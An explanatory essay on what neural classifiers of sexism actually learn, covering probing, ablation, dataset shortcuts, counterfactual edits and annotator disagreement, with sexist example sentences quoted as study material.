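# What neural text classifiers learn about contested social categories such as sexism

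## What it would mean to find a concept of sexism inside a text classifier

A text classifier is a trained model that assigns a piece of text to a category, usually with a probability. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, and social media companies use them to find abusive posts. Social scientists use them to count things in collections of text too large for anyone to read. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), for example, used a model to mark speeches in the parliamentary record as sexist or not.

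Many classifiers of this kind are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit the labels on a set of example texts. Each label is a category assigned by a rule or by a person, called an annotator. The annotators may have worked from a careful definition of sexism, but training uses only the texts and the labels, and many different rules would reproduce the same labels.

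So it makes sense to ask which rule a given network follows, and whether anyone can find out by examining the numbers inside it. A concept, for this purpose, is a rule for sorting cases that people can state or illustrate, such as "belittles women". Four short sentences show why the question is hard:

- The insult: "Women are stupid."
- The stereotype: "Women should be protected by men."
- The report: "My boss told me that women are stupid."
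- The neutral mention: "Two women are waiting for the bus."

Nearly everyone would call the insult sexist and the neutral mention harmless. Definitions disagree about the stereotype and the report, and so do classifiers.

### From words to a probability

*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015) describes the general method. The program looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and combines these into a single vector, for instance by adding or averaging them. Similar words tend to get similar vectors, so what the program learns about "dog" carries over to "cat", even if "cat" rarely appears in the training examples. The combined vector then goes through one or more layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers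 with zero. Without the non-linear function, several layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

The earlier layers produce an internal vector. A final linear step turns this vector into a score by multiplying each entry by a weight, summing the results, and adding a constant. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

A classifier small enough to work by hand needs only three numbers per word. Let "women" be (1, 0, 0), "stupid" (0, 2, 0) and "protected" (0, 0, 1), and let every other word be (0, 0, 0). Adding the word vectors of a sentence gives $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. One layer with two units follows, and then the final step:

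$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_3-1)$$

$$p=\sigma(4h_1+0\cdot h_2-2)$$

For the insult the sum is (1, 2, 0), so $h_1$ is 1, the score is 4 − 2 = 2, and the probability is 0.88. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

| Sentence | Sum of word vectors | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Probability of "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Stereotype | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
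| Report | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Neutral mention | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, the numbers that a unit or direction in the network takes for a given text. A feature is a unit or direction whose activation varies with some property of the text. Both units here are features, and they are easy to interpret because someone chose the weights by hand. In a real network, training sets the weights, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and few of those entries match a named concept so neatly. Adding word vectors also discards word order. Convolutional networks keep some of it by processing short runs of words. Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, adjust each word's vector based on the words around it.

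### A category that people dispute

Is 0.12 the wrong answer for the stereotype? That depends on what sexism covers, and competent speakers of English disagree about it.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) compares two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is an oil painting, because one of them says the paint is tempera, still mean the same thing by "oil". People who disagree about whether it is a work of art may accept all the same facts about the canvas and still differ about the proper use of the phrase. Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and religious traditions all give rise to disputes of this second kind, which no argument settles but which respectable arguments sustain. People use these terms to appraise something with several parts, which they can rank differently, and changing circumstances can alter it in unpredictable ways.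 Each side also knows that others contest its use of the term. In Gallie's invented example, a bowling game has no points and no referee, and supporters of rival teams each call their own side "the champions", some because they value speed and others because they value direction.

Gallie added two conditions to answer the objection that people who dispute a concept may merely be using one word for several different things. The rival uses must derive from an exemplar whose authority every side accepts, and it must be plausible that competition between them sustains or improves on what the exemplar achieved.

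Sexism fits Gallie's theory imperfectly. He wrote about words of praise, and "sexist" is a reproach, so the theory has to be extended to cover disapproval, as later theorists have done. It is also unclear what the acknowledged exemplar would be, though it might be the exclusion of women from the vote and the professions. But studying classifiers doesn't require the full theory. Sexism only needs to be contested in a weaker sense, in which competent users of the word dispute its correct application, partly because applying it expresses a value judgement. Gallie also notes in a footnote that a person's proper use of such a concept in one situation is no sure guide to their next, perhaps equally proper, use in another. This bears directly on machine learning because a set of labels is a record of past uses.

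The best-known division within sexism comes from psychology. *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996) distinguishes hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, from benevolent sexism, an attitude that feels positive to the person who holds it. The questionnaire has 22 statements, eleven for each form, which people rate from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". UC San Diego's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)* lists them all. "Women are too easily offended" is a hostile item. "Women should be cherished and protected by men" is a benevolent one, and the stereotype above is a shortened version of it. Although the two forms evaluate women in opposite ways, they correlate positively. In a later paper, *Hostile and benevolent sexism*, Glick and Fiske argued that both serve to justify traditional gender roles. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to call the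 stereotype sexist, but someone who takes sexism to be a kind of hostility does not.

Labelling rules differ on the same point. The instructions in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) define sexism as "any abuse or negative sentiment" directed at women because of their gender, and the stereotype, on a natural reading, contains neither. The instructions in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* provide two independent flags, hostile and benevolent, and list the idea that men should protect women and decide for them as a benevolent sub-type. The stereotype still may not qualify, because the benevolent flag also requires that the speaker use the flattering picture of women to justify restricting their roles. Separate flags resolve the part of the dispute that came from ambiguity, but they don't settle whether a speech with only the benevolent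 flag deserves to be criticized as sexist.

Annotation schemes also differ on whether a report of sexism counts as sexist. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a guideline for social media videos, puts "reported sexism" under non-sexist content, and *SWSR* (2021), a Chinese dataset, excludes neutral descriptions and testimonies. But *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of the field, describes a scheme in which reports of sexist behaviour are one of three kinds of sexist tweet. The same sentence can therefore be an example of sexism in one training set and a counterexample in another. Annotators also disagree with each other even when they share a guideline.

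### Four things "has learned sexism" can mean

When people say that a classifier has learned sexism, they may have in mind any of these:

- Label agreement: its outputs match the labels.
- Decodability: someone can work out the category from its activations.
- Coactivation: some feature inside it is active mainly on sexist text.
- Matching use: it computes its output from such a feature, and the feature's boundary is the boundary of the concept.

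Only matching use would justify saying that the classifier has the concept. Researchers can establish the other findings more easily, but none of them implies matching use.

Most performance figures measure how well a classifier's output agrees with annotators' labels. Suppose annotators labelled 100 of 1,000 tweets sexist, and a classifier flags 120 tweets, 80 of which carry the label. The other 40 flagged tweets are false positives, and the 20 labelled tweets it missed are false negatives. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged tweets that carry the label, 80/120 or 0.67. Recall ($R$) is the share of labelled tweets that were flagged, 80/100 or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.73 here. It is high only when both precision and recall are high. The false positive rate is the share of tweets not labelled sexist that the classifier flagged, 40/900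 or 4.4%.

If ten of those 900 tweets are victims' reports and the classifier wrongly flags all ten, its F1 score is 0.73. Classifying all ten correctly would raise the score only to 0.76, a difference that is easy to overlook.

The hand-made classifier shows the same thing, even with a perfect score. Its F1 is 1 on a collection that contains only insults and neutral mentions like the ones above, and so is the F1 of a rule that labels the stereotype sexist and the report not sexist. The two rules disagree on the stereotype and the report, but the collection contains neither, so testing on it can't distinguish them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) makes the general point that a network often has more parameters than training examples, in which case infinitely many settings fit the examples perfectly. One well-known image classifier told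 huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

Classifiers do make errors on sentences like the report. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that quote hateful remarks to rebut them. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of these replies as hate speech, and the toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, flagged 20%. Both models are now old, so these figures are historical. Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, ran five small open language models on tweets about women in the British parliament and found that the models often classified anti-sexist tweets as harmful. For tweets with three annotators, however, the study treated the label with the fewest votes as correct. A tweet could therefore count as anti-sexist when two of the three experts had labelled it otherwise,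 and some of the models' "errors" match the majority's judgment.

Decodability is a claim about what information the activations contain. The usual test is a probe, a simpler classifier that researchers train on the activations of the classifier they are studying. In the hand-made example, a probe could add $h_1$ and $h_2$ and flag any text where the sum exceeds 0.5. It would flag both the insult and the stereotype but not the neutral mention. The activations therefore contain information about benevolent sexism, but the classifier doesn't use it. The weight on $h_2$ is zero, so the stereotype gets the same 0.12 as the text about the women at the bus stop. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that early work largely assumed that a model uses whatever a probe can find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, says that a representation may contain information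 left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A probe may also succeed by memorising which words go with which answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this problem and the standard precaution, a control task in which words get random labels. If a probe does as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is not evidence of what the network has learned.

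Coactivation sounds closer to having the concept, because it involves a particular feature. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. On the collection of insults and neutral mentions, $h_1$ meets that definition perfectly for "insults women". But for the sentence "A stupid, stupid film", the word vectors add up to (0, 4, 0), $h_1$ is 2, and the classifier calls the sentence sexist with a probability of 0.998. Someone who had named the feature from its behaviour on the original collection would have had no evidence that this would happen.

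The definition also leaves open whether the feature affects the model's predictions. Freiesleben therefore says that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The evidence that a part can meet the first condition without the second comes mostly from image networks. In one network, researchers matched as many as 37 units to "airplane". Removing units matched to objects reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the idea that single units represent concepts, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. That expectation is a guess, because if the 37 units have the same function, one would expect the network to manage without any one of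 them even when it relies on the group.

Ablation means removing a feature to see how the prediction changes. Setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the insult's score from 0.88 to 0.12, while setting $h_2$ to zero changes no prediction. In a network of two units, this is enough to show that the classifier uses $h_1$. Ablation is less conclusive in larger networks. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output doesn't prove the feature was unused, since a redundant copy or another pathway may have produced the same output.

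A changed output can mislead as well. One common procedure takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and subtracts from the internal vector $h$ whatever lies along it:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The probe that adds $h_1$ and $h_2$ has the direction (1, 1). Subtracting the insult's component along this direction changes its internal vector from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.50. The classifier relies on $h_1$ alone, and the probability falls because the probe's direction overlaps with that of $h_1$. The fall could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier relies on the wide notion of sexism that the probe decodes, which includes the stereotype.

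Suppose the ablation is clean. There is still the feature's boundary to compare with the concept's, and that takes sentences on which the candidate concepts disagree. Here the dispute about the category comes back. If sexism means abuse or negative sentiment towards women, the hand-made classifier is right about the stereotype and arguably wrong about the report. If it includes the benevolent kind and exempts testimony, the classifier is wrong about both. Under the scheme that treats reports as a kind of sexist tweet, it gets the report right. Until someone says which rule they mean, there is no fact about whether $h_1$ matches "sexism". (Under every one of these rules, it is wrong about the film.)

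### Faithful and plausible explanations

The classifier flagged the insult, with a score of 0.88, because a sum passed a threshold. Most people would accept the explanation that the sentence belittles women, but this is untrue, and two insults aimed at a film also pass the threshold.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reports what the model used, and it can have either quality without the other. Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone who has to act on it, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation reports what the model used.

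Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used in tests of faithfulness. People who already understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. The rating instructions in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, still include separate scores from 1 to 5 for the plausibility and the faithfulness of the words that an explanation highlights. If people supply those scores, Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that the faithfulness scores are likely to measure plausibility too.

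A test on the model itself can count as evidence for an explanation. If the explanation picks out certain words as the reason for a prediction, we can erase those words and see whether the prediction changes, or keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. One weakness of these tests is that they assume each word contributes independently of the others, which isn't true of "women" and "stupid" in the hand-made classifier. Also, any explanation much simpler than the network will fail some tests, because it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model, task or range of inputs. For example, "It flags texts that contain both a word for women and an insult" describes the hand-made classifier fairly well when the texts are about women, but badly when they are film reviews.

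## How sexism was defined, labelled and tested with rewritten sentences

In the late 2010s, researchers often trained classifiers of sexism and other abuse on a set of about 16,000 labelled tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for two months using words likely to appear in abusive posts, and labelled each tweet as sexist, racist or neither with the help of one outside annotator. Some kind of search was hard to avoid because abusive tweets are rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so 16,000 random tweets would contain about 16 to 480 abusive ones.

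### Football commentators and two prolific accounts

The search had side effects, which showed up as a suspiciously high classifier score. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in the set contain an openly abusive word, which ought to make the rest hard to detect. But a standard classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of about 0.80, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 on two other collections with a similar shortage of explicit abuse.

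Wiegand and colleagues looked for words that go with the abusive class, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the probability that a tweet contains word $w$ and belongs to class $c$. The formula gives zero if the word and the class are unrelated, and its maximum if the word appears only in that class, whether the word is an insult or the name of a sport. In a nearly random sample of tweets, the ten highest-scoring words were almost all obscenities and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the tweets came from an argument about whether women should commentate on football, and hardly any tweets in the other class mentioned the subject.

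A classifier trained on this set therefore had an easy way to score well. Wiegand and colleagues ran one on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, and it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Deleting 25 topic words from the data lowered the macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and deleting the 17 original search words lowered it to 0.76. Most of the score remained, so these words don't fully explain it, but the 25 came from an arbitrary cut-off at the top hundred words, and there were surely more.

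The other shortcut was authorship. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, so a classifier could label most of those tweets correctly by learning the two authors' habits and favourite subjects, without learning any rule about sexism.

When Wiegand and colleagues trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested on five other abuse datasets, macro-F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. One can't blame the sampling for all of that, since the other datasets used other definitions and only one of the five came entirely from Twitter. But the result on the football tweets has no such excuse. Label agreement, the weakest of the four things that "has learned sexism" can mean, was high on this dataset partly because the classifier had learned something about sport. (Researchers went on using the tweets anyway, including a team that asked crowd workers to judge the features of a model trained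 on them.)

### A codebook built from questionnaires

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) examined the labels as well as the sampling. They describe sexism as a construct, the social scientist's word for something abstract that can only be measured indirectly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight, but however consistent its readings are, it has low validity as a measure of health. A sexism classifier that responds to mentions of football also has low validity, and a better F1 score on the same data wouldn't fix that.

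To find out what a valid measure of sexism should cover, Samory and colleagues gathered 941 statements from questionnaires about sexist attitudes, which psychologists have been writing since the 1930s. Their sources included the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. They removed 72 duplicates and 105 statements that were too sexual or too specific to one country, religion or kind of respondent. Of the remaining 764 statements, 536 express a sexist view and 228 express the opposite.

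One of the team, who had a background in social psychology, sorted the sexist statements from the seven most relevant scales into four categories of sexist content:

- Behavioural expectations: rules for how women (or men) ought to behave. A tweet in this category: "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games".
- Stereotypes and comparisons: claims about how the sexes differ, such as "Men are better leaders than women."
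- Endorsements of inequality: statements that admit an inequality and defend it, for instance that employers should prefer men for many jobs.
- Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism: for instance, that women who ask for equality really want special favours.

Five crowd workers then sorted the same 91 statements. At least three of them chose the same category for 78 statements, and this majority matched the psychologist's choice for 63 of those. Nearly all the matches were in the first two categories. In the other two, the crowd agreed with the psychologist only about half the time.

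Questionnaires miss some sexism because they consist of politely worded opinions, while much online sexism expresses no opinion. "Basic bitch", for example, makes no claim about women that anyone could agree or disagree with. The codebook therefore has a second, independent question about phrasing, with three answers: uncivil and sexist, uncivil but not sexist ("Are you fucking stupid?"), and civil. A text counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

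Under this codebook, the sentence about men protecting women is sexist, most likely because it states a behavioural expectation. The sentence about the boss probably isn't, because the content question is about opinions that the speaker expresses.

The separation made a large difference to Waseem and Hovy's data. Samory and colleagues gave crowd workers 678 tweets from the sexist class, and a majority of the five raters found only 278 of them (41%) sexist. Of another 678 tweets, from a later collection of benevolent sexism that other researchers had added to the set, a majority found 183 (27%) sexist. Many of the rejected tweets were simply vicious. In one, the writer hoped that Kat, a television host, would be hit by a bus several times. Samory and colleagues say that the earlier annotators had mislabelled these tweets. That seems right for the tweet about Kat, but in other cases the earlier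 annotators may have been following a different rule.

They also collected new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". Raters who saw the phrase tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist, so the team removed the phrase before labelling. Even without it, a majority of raters found 773 of 1,280 tweets (60%) sexist.

Psychologists validated these scales as measures of the people who fill them in. This gives the codebook weaker support than it seems to, because a statement from a scale isn't necessarily sexist when somebody posts it. Samory and colleagues checked this by asking crowd workers about all 764 statements, and the majority verdict matched the scale in 743 cases, or 97%. But these workers had first passed a test on the codebook, meant to screen out people with "overly subjective notions of sexism", so the figure partly measures how well they had absorbed it. Most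 of the 21 mismatches were statements of benevolent sexism or of sexism against men, on which one would expect people who otherwise agree about sexism to disagree.

### Changing a few words

For the study's best-known test, crowd workers were asked to change sexist sentences as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. For example, a worker could edit "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or replacing "smart" with "tall". Workers produced about 2,200 edits from 1,303 sexist texts. Other raters then labelled the edits, and the team threw out the 2.3% that still seemed sexist.

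An edited sentence keeps the subject, the style and nearly all the words of the original, so a classifier that relies on any of those will treat the two alike. The hand-made classifier makes this mistake on "Women are not stupid". The word "not" has the vector (0, 0, 0), so the sentence scores 0.88, the same as the insult. The classifier correctly gives "Women are tall" a score of 0.12. Whether an edit exposes a bad rule depends on which word the editor changed, so a test needs many edits from many people.

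Samory and colleagues built two versions of each test set, both with the same sexist texts and an equal number of non-sexist ones. In the edited version, the non-sexist texts were all edits. They trained three kinds of model: a logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word, a convolutional network, and BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text.

On the combined data from Waseem and Hovy and the benevolent collection, the logistic regression's macro-F1 was around 0.90 on the original test and below 0.70 on the edited one. Guessing would score about 0.50. The sexist half of the test was unchanged, so if the model had correctly classified about 90% of each class in the original test, a score below 0.70 means that it flagged about half or more of the edited sentences as sexist. The other models' scores also fell considerably.

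The team then retrained the models with edits making up half of the non-sexist examples, or a quarter of all the training data. The retrained models did at least as well on edited tweets as on unedited ones. They also caught between 1% and 10% more of the original sexist texts, depending on the dataset.

That sounds like a model that has been cured of its shortcuts. The words with the largest weights in the logistic regression suggest a more mixed result:

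| | Trained on original tweets | Trained with edits included |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "sexist" | sexist 3.83, girl 2.94, rt 2.89, man 2.05, not 1.80 | sexist 4.57, girl 3.28, women 3.19, man 2.80, girls 1.63 |
| Towards "not sexist" | love −1.28, people −1.11, kat −1.07, happy −0.78, without −0.78 | people −1.77, kid −1.26, person −1.12, love −1.02, racist −0.89 |

Two obvious artefacts have gone from the list: "rt", which marks a retweet, and the name of the television host. Samory and colleagues rightly count this as progress. However, "women" has entered the list, the weights on "girl" and "man" have grown, and "people", "kid" and "person" now count more heavily towards "not sexist". An editor would use those last three words to remove the women from a sentence. Weights from two separately trained models are only roughly comparable, but this model probably replaced a shortcut based on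 a television show with one based on gender words. Such a model would classify many of the edited sentences correctly, but it would also be biased towards flagging the sentence about two women at a bus stop.

In the same study, a baseline that used only that shortcut, flagging every text with a gendered word, reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on the earlier researchers' labels. The edits also only turned sexist sentences into harmless ones, never a harmless sentence about women into a sexist one. A model that relies only on the word "women" would have had trouble telling apart two such sentences that differed by a small change.

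The edits test reliability, meaning whether a measurement holds up when the wording varies. To test validity, Samory and colleagues used the questionnaire statements, and every model did poorly on them. Of the models trained on other material, BERT did best, scoring 0.60, or 0.63 when its training data included edits. A logistic regression trained on the earlier researchers' labels scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A model trained on the statements themselves still scored only 0.72, so the formal style of questionnaires can't be the whole difficulty, though it is part of it.

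### Edits written by people and by machines

People take a long time to rewrite thousands of sentences. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tried three language models for the job: the then-current version of ChatGPT, Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a smaller model built to vary sentences. They then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on original texts plus edits from each source, and tested it on other datasets.

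Human edits made the classifier better on unfamiliar data but somewhat worse on data like its training set. Edits by ChatGPT alone also helped, but less, and edits by the other two models did badly. For sexism, the best training set mixed human and machine edits.

Many of the machine edits failed to remove the sexism. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to say that men are less willing, which replaces one stereotype with another. Two of the researchers labelled 300 machine edits of sexist texts by hand and judged that 57% were still sexist. For ChatGPT the figure was 14%. All three models are now old, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but all these sentences were labelled as not sexist in the classifier's training data.

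ChatGPT's rewrites had the opposite problem of changing too much. ChatGPT changed 11.6 words per sexist sentence, compared with about 2.4 for people. It rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the speaker had no preference between female and male ones. A classifier could tell such a rewrite from the original by almost any of their many differences, including tone and length.

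However, people and ChatGPT both often removed sexism from a sentence by deleting the gendered word. Sen and colleagues found that a classifier learned more easily from such edits, but warn that they may teach it to flag harmless texts that mention women. This supports the less favorable interpretation of the word weights above.

### Trained annotators and forum moderators

Samory and colleagues settled disagreements between raters by majority vote. Other projects have handled them quite differently.

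The sexism task at SemEval 2023, part of an annual series of competitions in language processing, was designed with a focus on getting annotators to agree. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe 20,000 posts from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right, sampled in six ways so that no single list of search words would dominate. The top level of the taxonomy separates sexist posts from those that are not sexist. The second divides sexist posts into four categories: threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion. The third divides these into eleven finer types.

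The taxonomy's top-level definition of sexism is "any abuse, implicit or explicit", directed at women because of their gender. The definition alone doesn't make clear whether the sentence about protecting women counts. It counts under the full taxonomy because one of the eleven types, listed under animosity, is the backhanded compliment, with the example "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

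Nineteen women did the labelling after passing a screening test of 200 posts. Three of them labelled each post, and an expert decided whenever they weren't unanimous on the top-level question. Kirk and colleagues call this approach prescriptive because annotators were meant to apply the guidelines rather than their own beliefs. They had also tried untrained crowd workers on the 200 screening posts. The crowd's majority vote was right on 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others, so it called nearly everything sexist. The trained annotators were right 96% of the time. "Right" means agreeing with the organisers, so these figures show that training teaches annotators to apply the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines are good.

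Even so, annotators often disagreed about the finer types. According to *Explaining Matters* (2025), an analysis of the disagreements in the test set, the casual use of gendered slurs had the highest rate of full agreement among the eleven types, at 33%. The rate for threats of harm was 0%, though the test set contained only 16 of them. Classifiers also did worse on the finer types, with the best system in the competition scoring a macro-F1 of 0.87 on the top-level question and 0.56 on the eleven types.

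When someone else labels the same posts without the training, the result looks very different. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* gave 1,200 of the SemEval posts and 400 from another misogyny dataset to 43 crowd workers, with the relevant parts of the original instructions. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed ($D_o$) with the disagreement one would expect by chance ($D_e$):

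$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The crowd workers' alpha was 0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their majority vote matched the original labels on 70.8% of posts, but two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions would match on about 61%.

Some of this disagreement followed people's values, as one would expect for a contested category. Workers who scored high on a scale of authoritarian attitudes were more likely to call a post sexist, while those who scored high on support for social hierarchy, or on hostility to feminist demands, were less likely to. Gender made no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But an alpha of 0.02 is too low for differing values to explain all of the disagreement, since people who share a view of sexism should agree with each other. Some workers were probably confused or careless.

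*Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (Petrak and Krenn, 2022) describes a project at an Austrian newspaper that, by contrast, kept the disagreement between annotators. The project was meant to help the paper's moderators, because only a third of the users who took part in discussions were women, and sexist comments were one reason. Eight annotators, seven of them experienced moderators, rated 6,600 comments from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme), usually with three people per comment. The guidelines were meant to reflect moderators' daily work, not to define sexism in general.

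Alpha was 0.36 when any two different ratings counted as a full disagreement, and 0.64 when neighbouring ratings counted as a smaller one. So the moderators agreed much more on roughly how bad a comment was than on its exact grade. Alpha was 0.60 for whether a comment was misogynistic at all. Petrak and Krenn chose not to publish one official label per comment because "it would be wrong to assume there is a single correct value".

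A classifier still needs something to learn from, so they tried two rules. One took the most frequent rating, and the other took the highest rating that anyone had given. The best macro-F1 for the yes-or-no question was 0.76 under the first rule and 0.78 under the second. Both sets of labels were about equally learnable, so the scores offer no reason to prefer either. The choice is about whether one worried moderator should be enough to flag a comment, and that is a question for the newspaper. (The classifier also had a mild form of the football problem. Many of the harmless comments it flagged were on subjects that often come up in misogynist ones.)

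A larger dataset followed in 2024 for a competition. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (2024) reports that at least four of ten annotators rated each of the 7,984 comments. The test data listed which annotators had rated each comment but not the ratings they gave.

### Training on the disagreement

If annotators split two to one, a majority label tells the classifier that the text is sexist and leaves out the rest. A soft label keeps the proportion. When a share $s$ of the annotators called a text sexist and the classifier gives it a probability $\hat{s}$, training tries to make this quantity small:

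$$-\,s\log\hat{s}-(1-s)\log(1-\hat{s})$$

It is smallest when $\hat{s}=s$. For a two-to-one split, the classifier should therefore output 0.67, whereas a majority label would push the output towards 1. A third option, called perspectivist, is to predict each annotator's label separately.

EXIST, a series of competitions on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, began using soft labels in 2023. Six annotators of varying gender and age labelled each tweet, and the organisers scored systems on how well they predicted both the majority label and the distribution of the six labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that the team ranked first on majority labels came only 14th to 16th on distributions.

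Bazaid and Zubiaga's own dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment, and they disagreed on 34% of them. On clear test cases hidden among the comments, each annotator was right at least 95% of the time. When annotators saw a comment again in a later batch, they gave the same answer 93% of the time, though this check covered only 96 comments. Any two annotators agreed with each other on about 77% of comments. The gap suggests that most of the disagreement came from annotators consistently applying different standards, rather than from carelessness. In the Moroccan group, one annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55% sexist.

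The three training methods made almost no difference to macro-F1, the usual score. Averaged over two Arabic language models, it was 0.765 with majority labels and 0.774 with either of the others. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models had learned to be less confident in general, and none could reliably identify which comments were disputed. A reader who understood what people disagree about when they discuss sexism should be able to do that, at least roughly.

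Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model that they prompted with the annotators' definition and a few examples. Its F1 score on the combined test set was 0.799, against 0.771 for the better of the two Arabic models. The mistakes were of opposite kinds. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles that the annotators had not labelled sexist, while the Arabic models missed implicit sexism, benevolent sexism and rules about how women should behave. A moderator who replaced the better Arabic model with GPT-5.6 Terra would therefore remove different people's comments, even though the two F1 scores are close.

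### Can a classifier do better than its labels?

One could argue that a classifier can learn only to label texts as its annotators did, and that any departure from their labels is an error. Its training data consist only of texts and labels, and the labels record how particular people applied the word "sexist" under particular instructions. On this view, a perfect classifier for the SemEval data has learned how nineteen women in Britain applied a particular set of guidelines, and it makes no sense to ask whether it has also learned what sexism is.

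A good objection is that a classifier needn't copy its annotators' mistakes. Suppose the guidelines determine a correct label for each text, and annotators mislabel one text in ten at random, regardless of its wording. Then nine in ten of the texts with a given kind of wording have the correct label. A classifier that learns the more common label for each kind will always be right, even though a tenth of its training labels were wrong. Tested against labels with the same rate of random errors, it would appear to be 90% accurate.

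Something like this may have happened at SemEval. The ten best systems all contradicted the label on 162 of the 4,000 test posts. Two of the organisers reviewed 100 of these posts and judged the label wrong in 24. They knew that all ten systems had contradicted the labels, which may have swayed them, and they considered nine of the 24 to be grey areas. Still, in at least one of the 24, the classifiers' answer very likely fit the guidelines when the annotators' label didn't.

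But the standard in those 24 cases was still the guidelines, as interpreted by two people who had helped write them. A classifier that filters out annotators' random errors reproduces their labelling practice more consistently, but it can't filter out their consistent mistakes because it can't distinguish them from the labelling rule. In some of the other 76 posts, all ten systems flagged women's complaints about sexism, so the classifiers also made consistent mistakes of their own.

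Another objection is that the models' behaviour can draw on more than the annotators' labels. Before they were given any of these labels, BERT and its successors were trained on a large amount of text, including many people using the word "sexist" and arguing about it. GPT-5.6 Terra's treatment of modesty advice could be an example. It may have followed a wider usage in which telling women how to dress is sexist, whatever three Egyptian or Saudi annotators thought. If so, it went beyond the labels but adopted another group's usage, and whether that is an improvement depends on which group one thinks is right.

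Learning from examples doesn't seem to rule out getting past them. People also learn what "sexist" means from examples, mostly by hearing others use the word, and nobody concludes that they can at best recover their parents' labelling practice, as the argument would imply. But people show that they have got past their examples by giving reasons, noticing that an old judgement conflicts with another, and changing their minds, and a classifier's label is not evidence that it has done any of these things.

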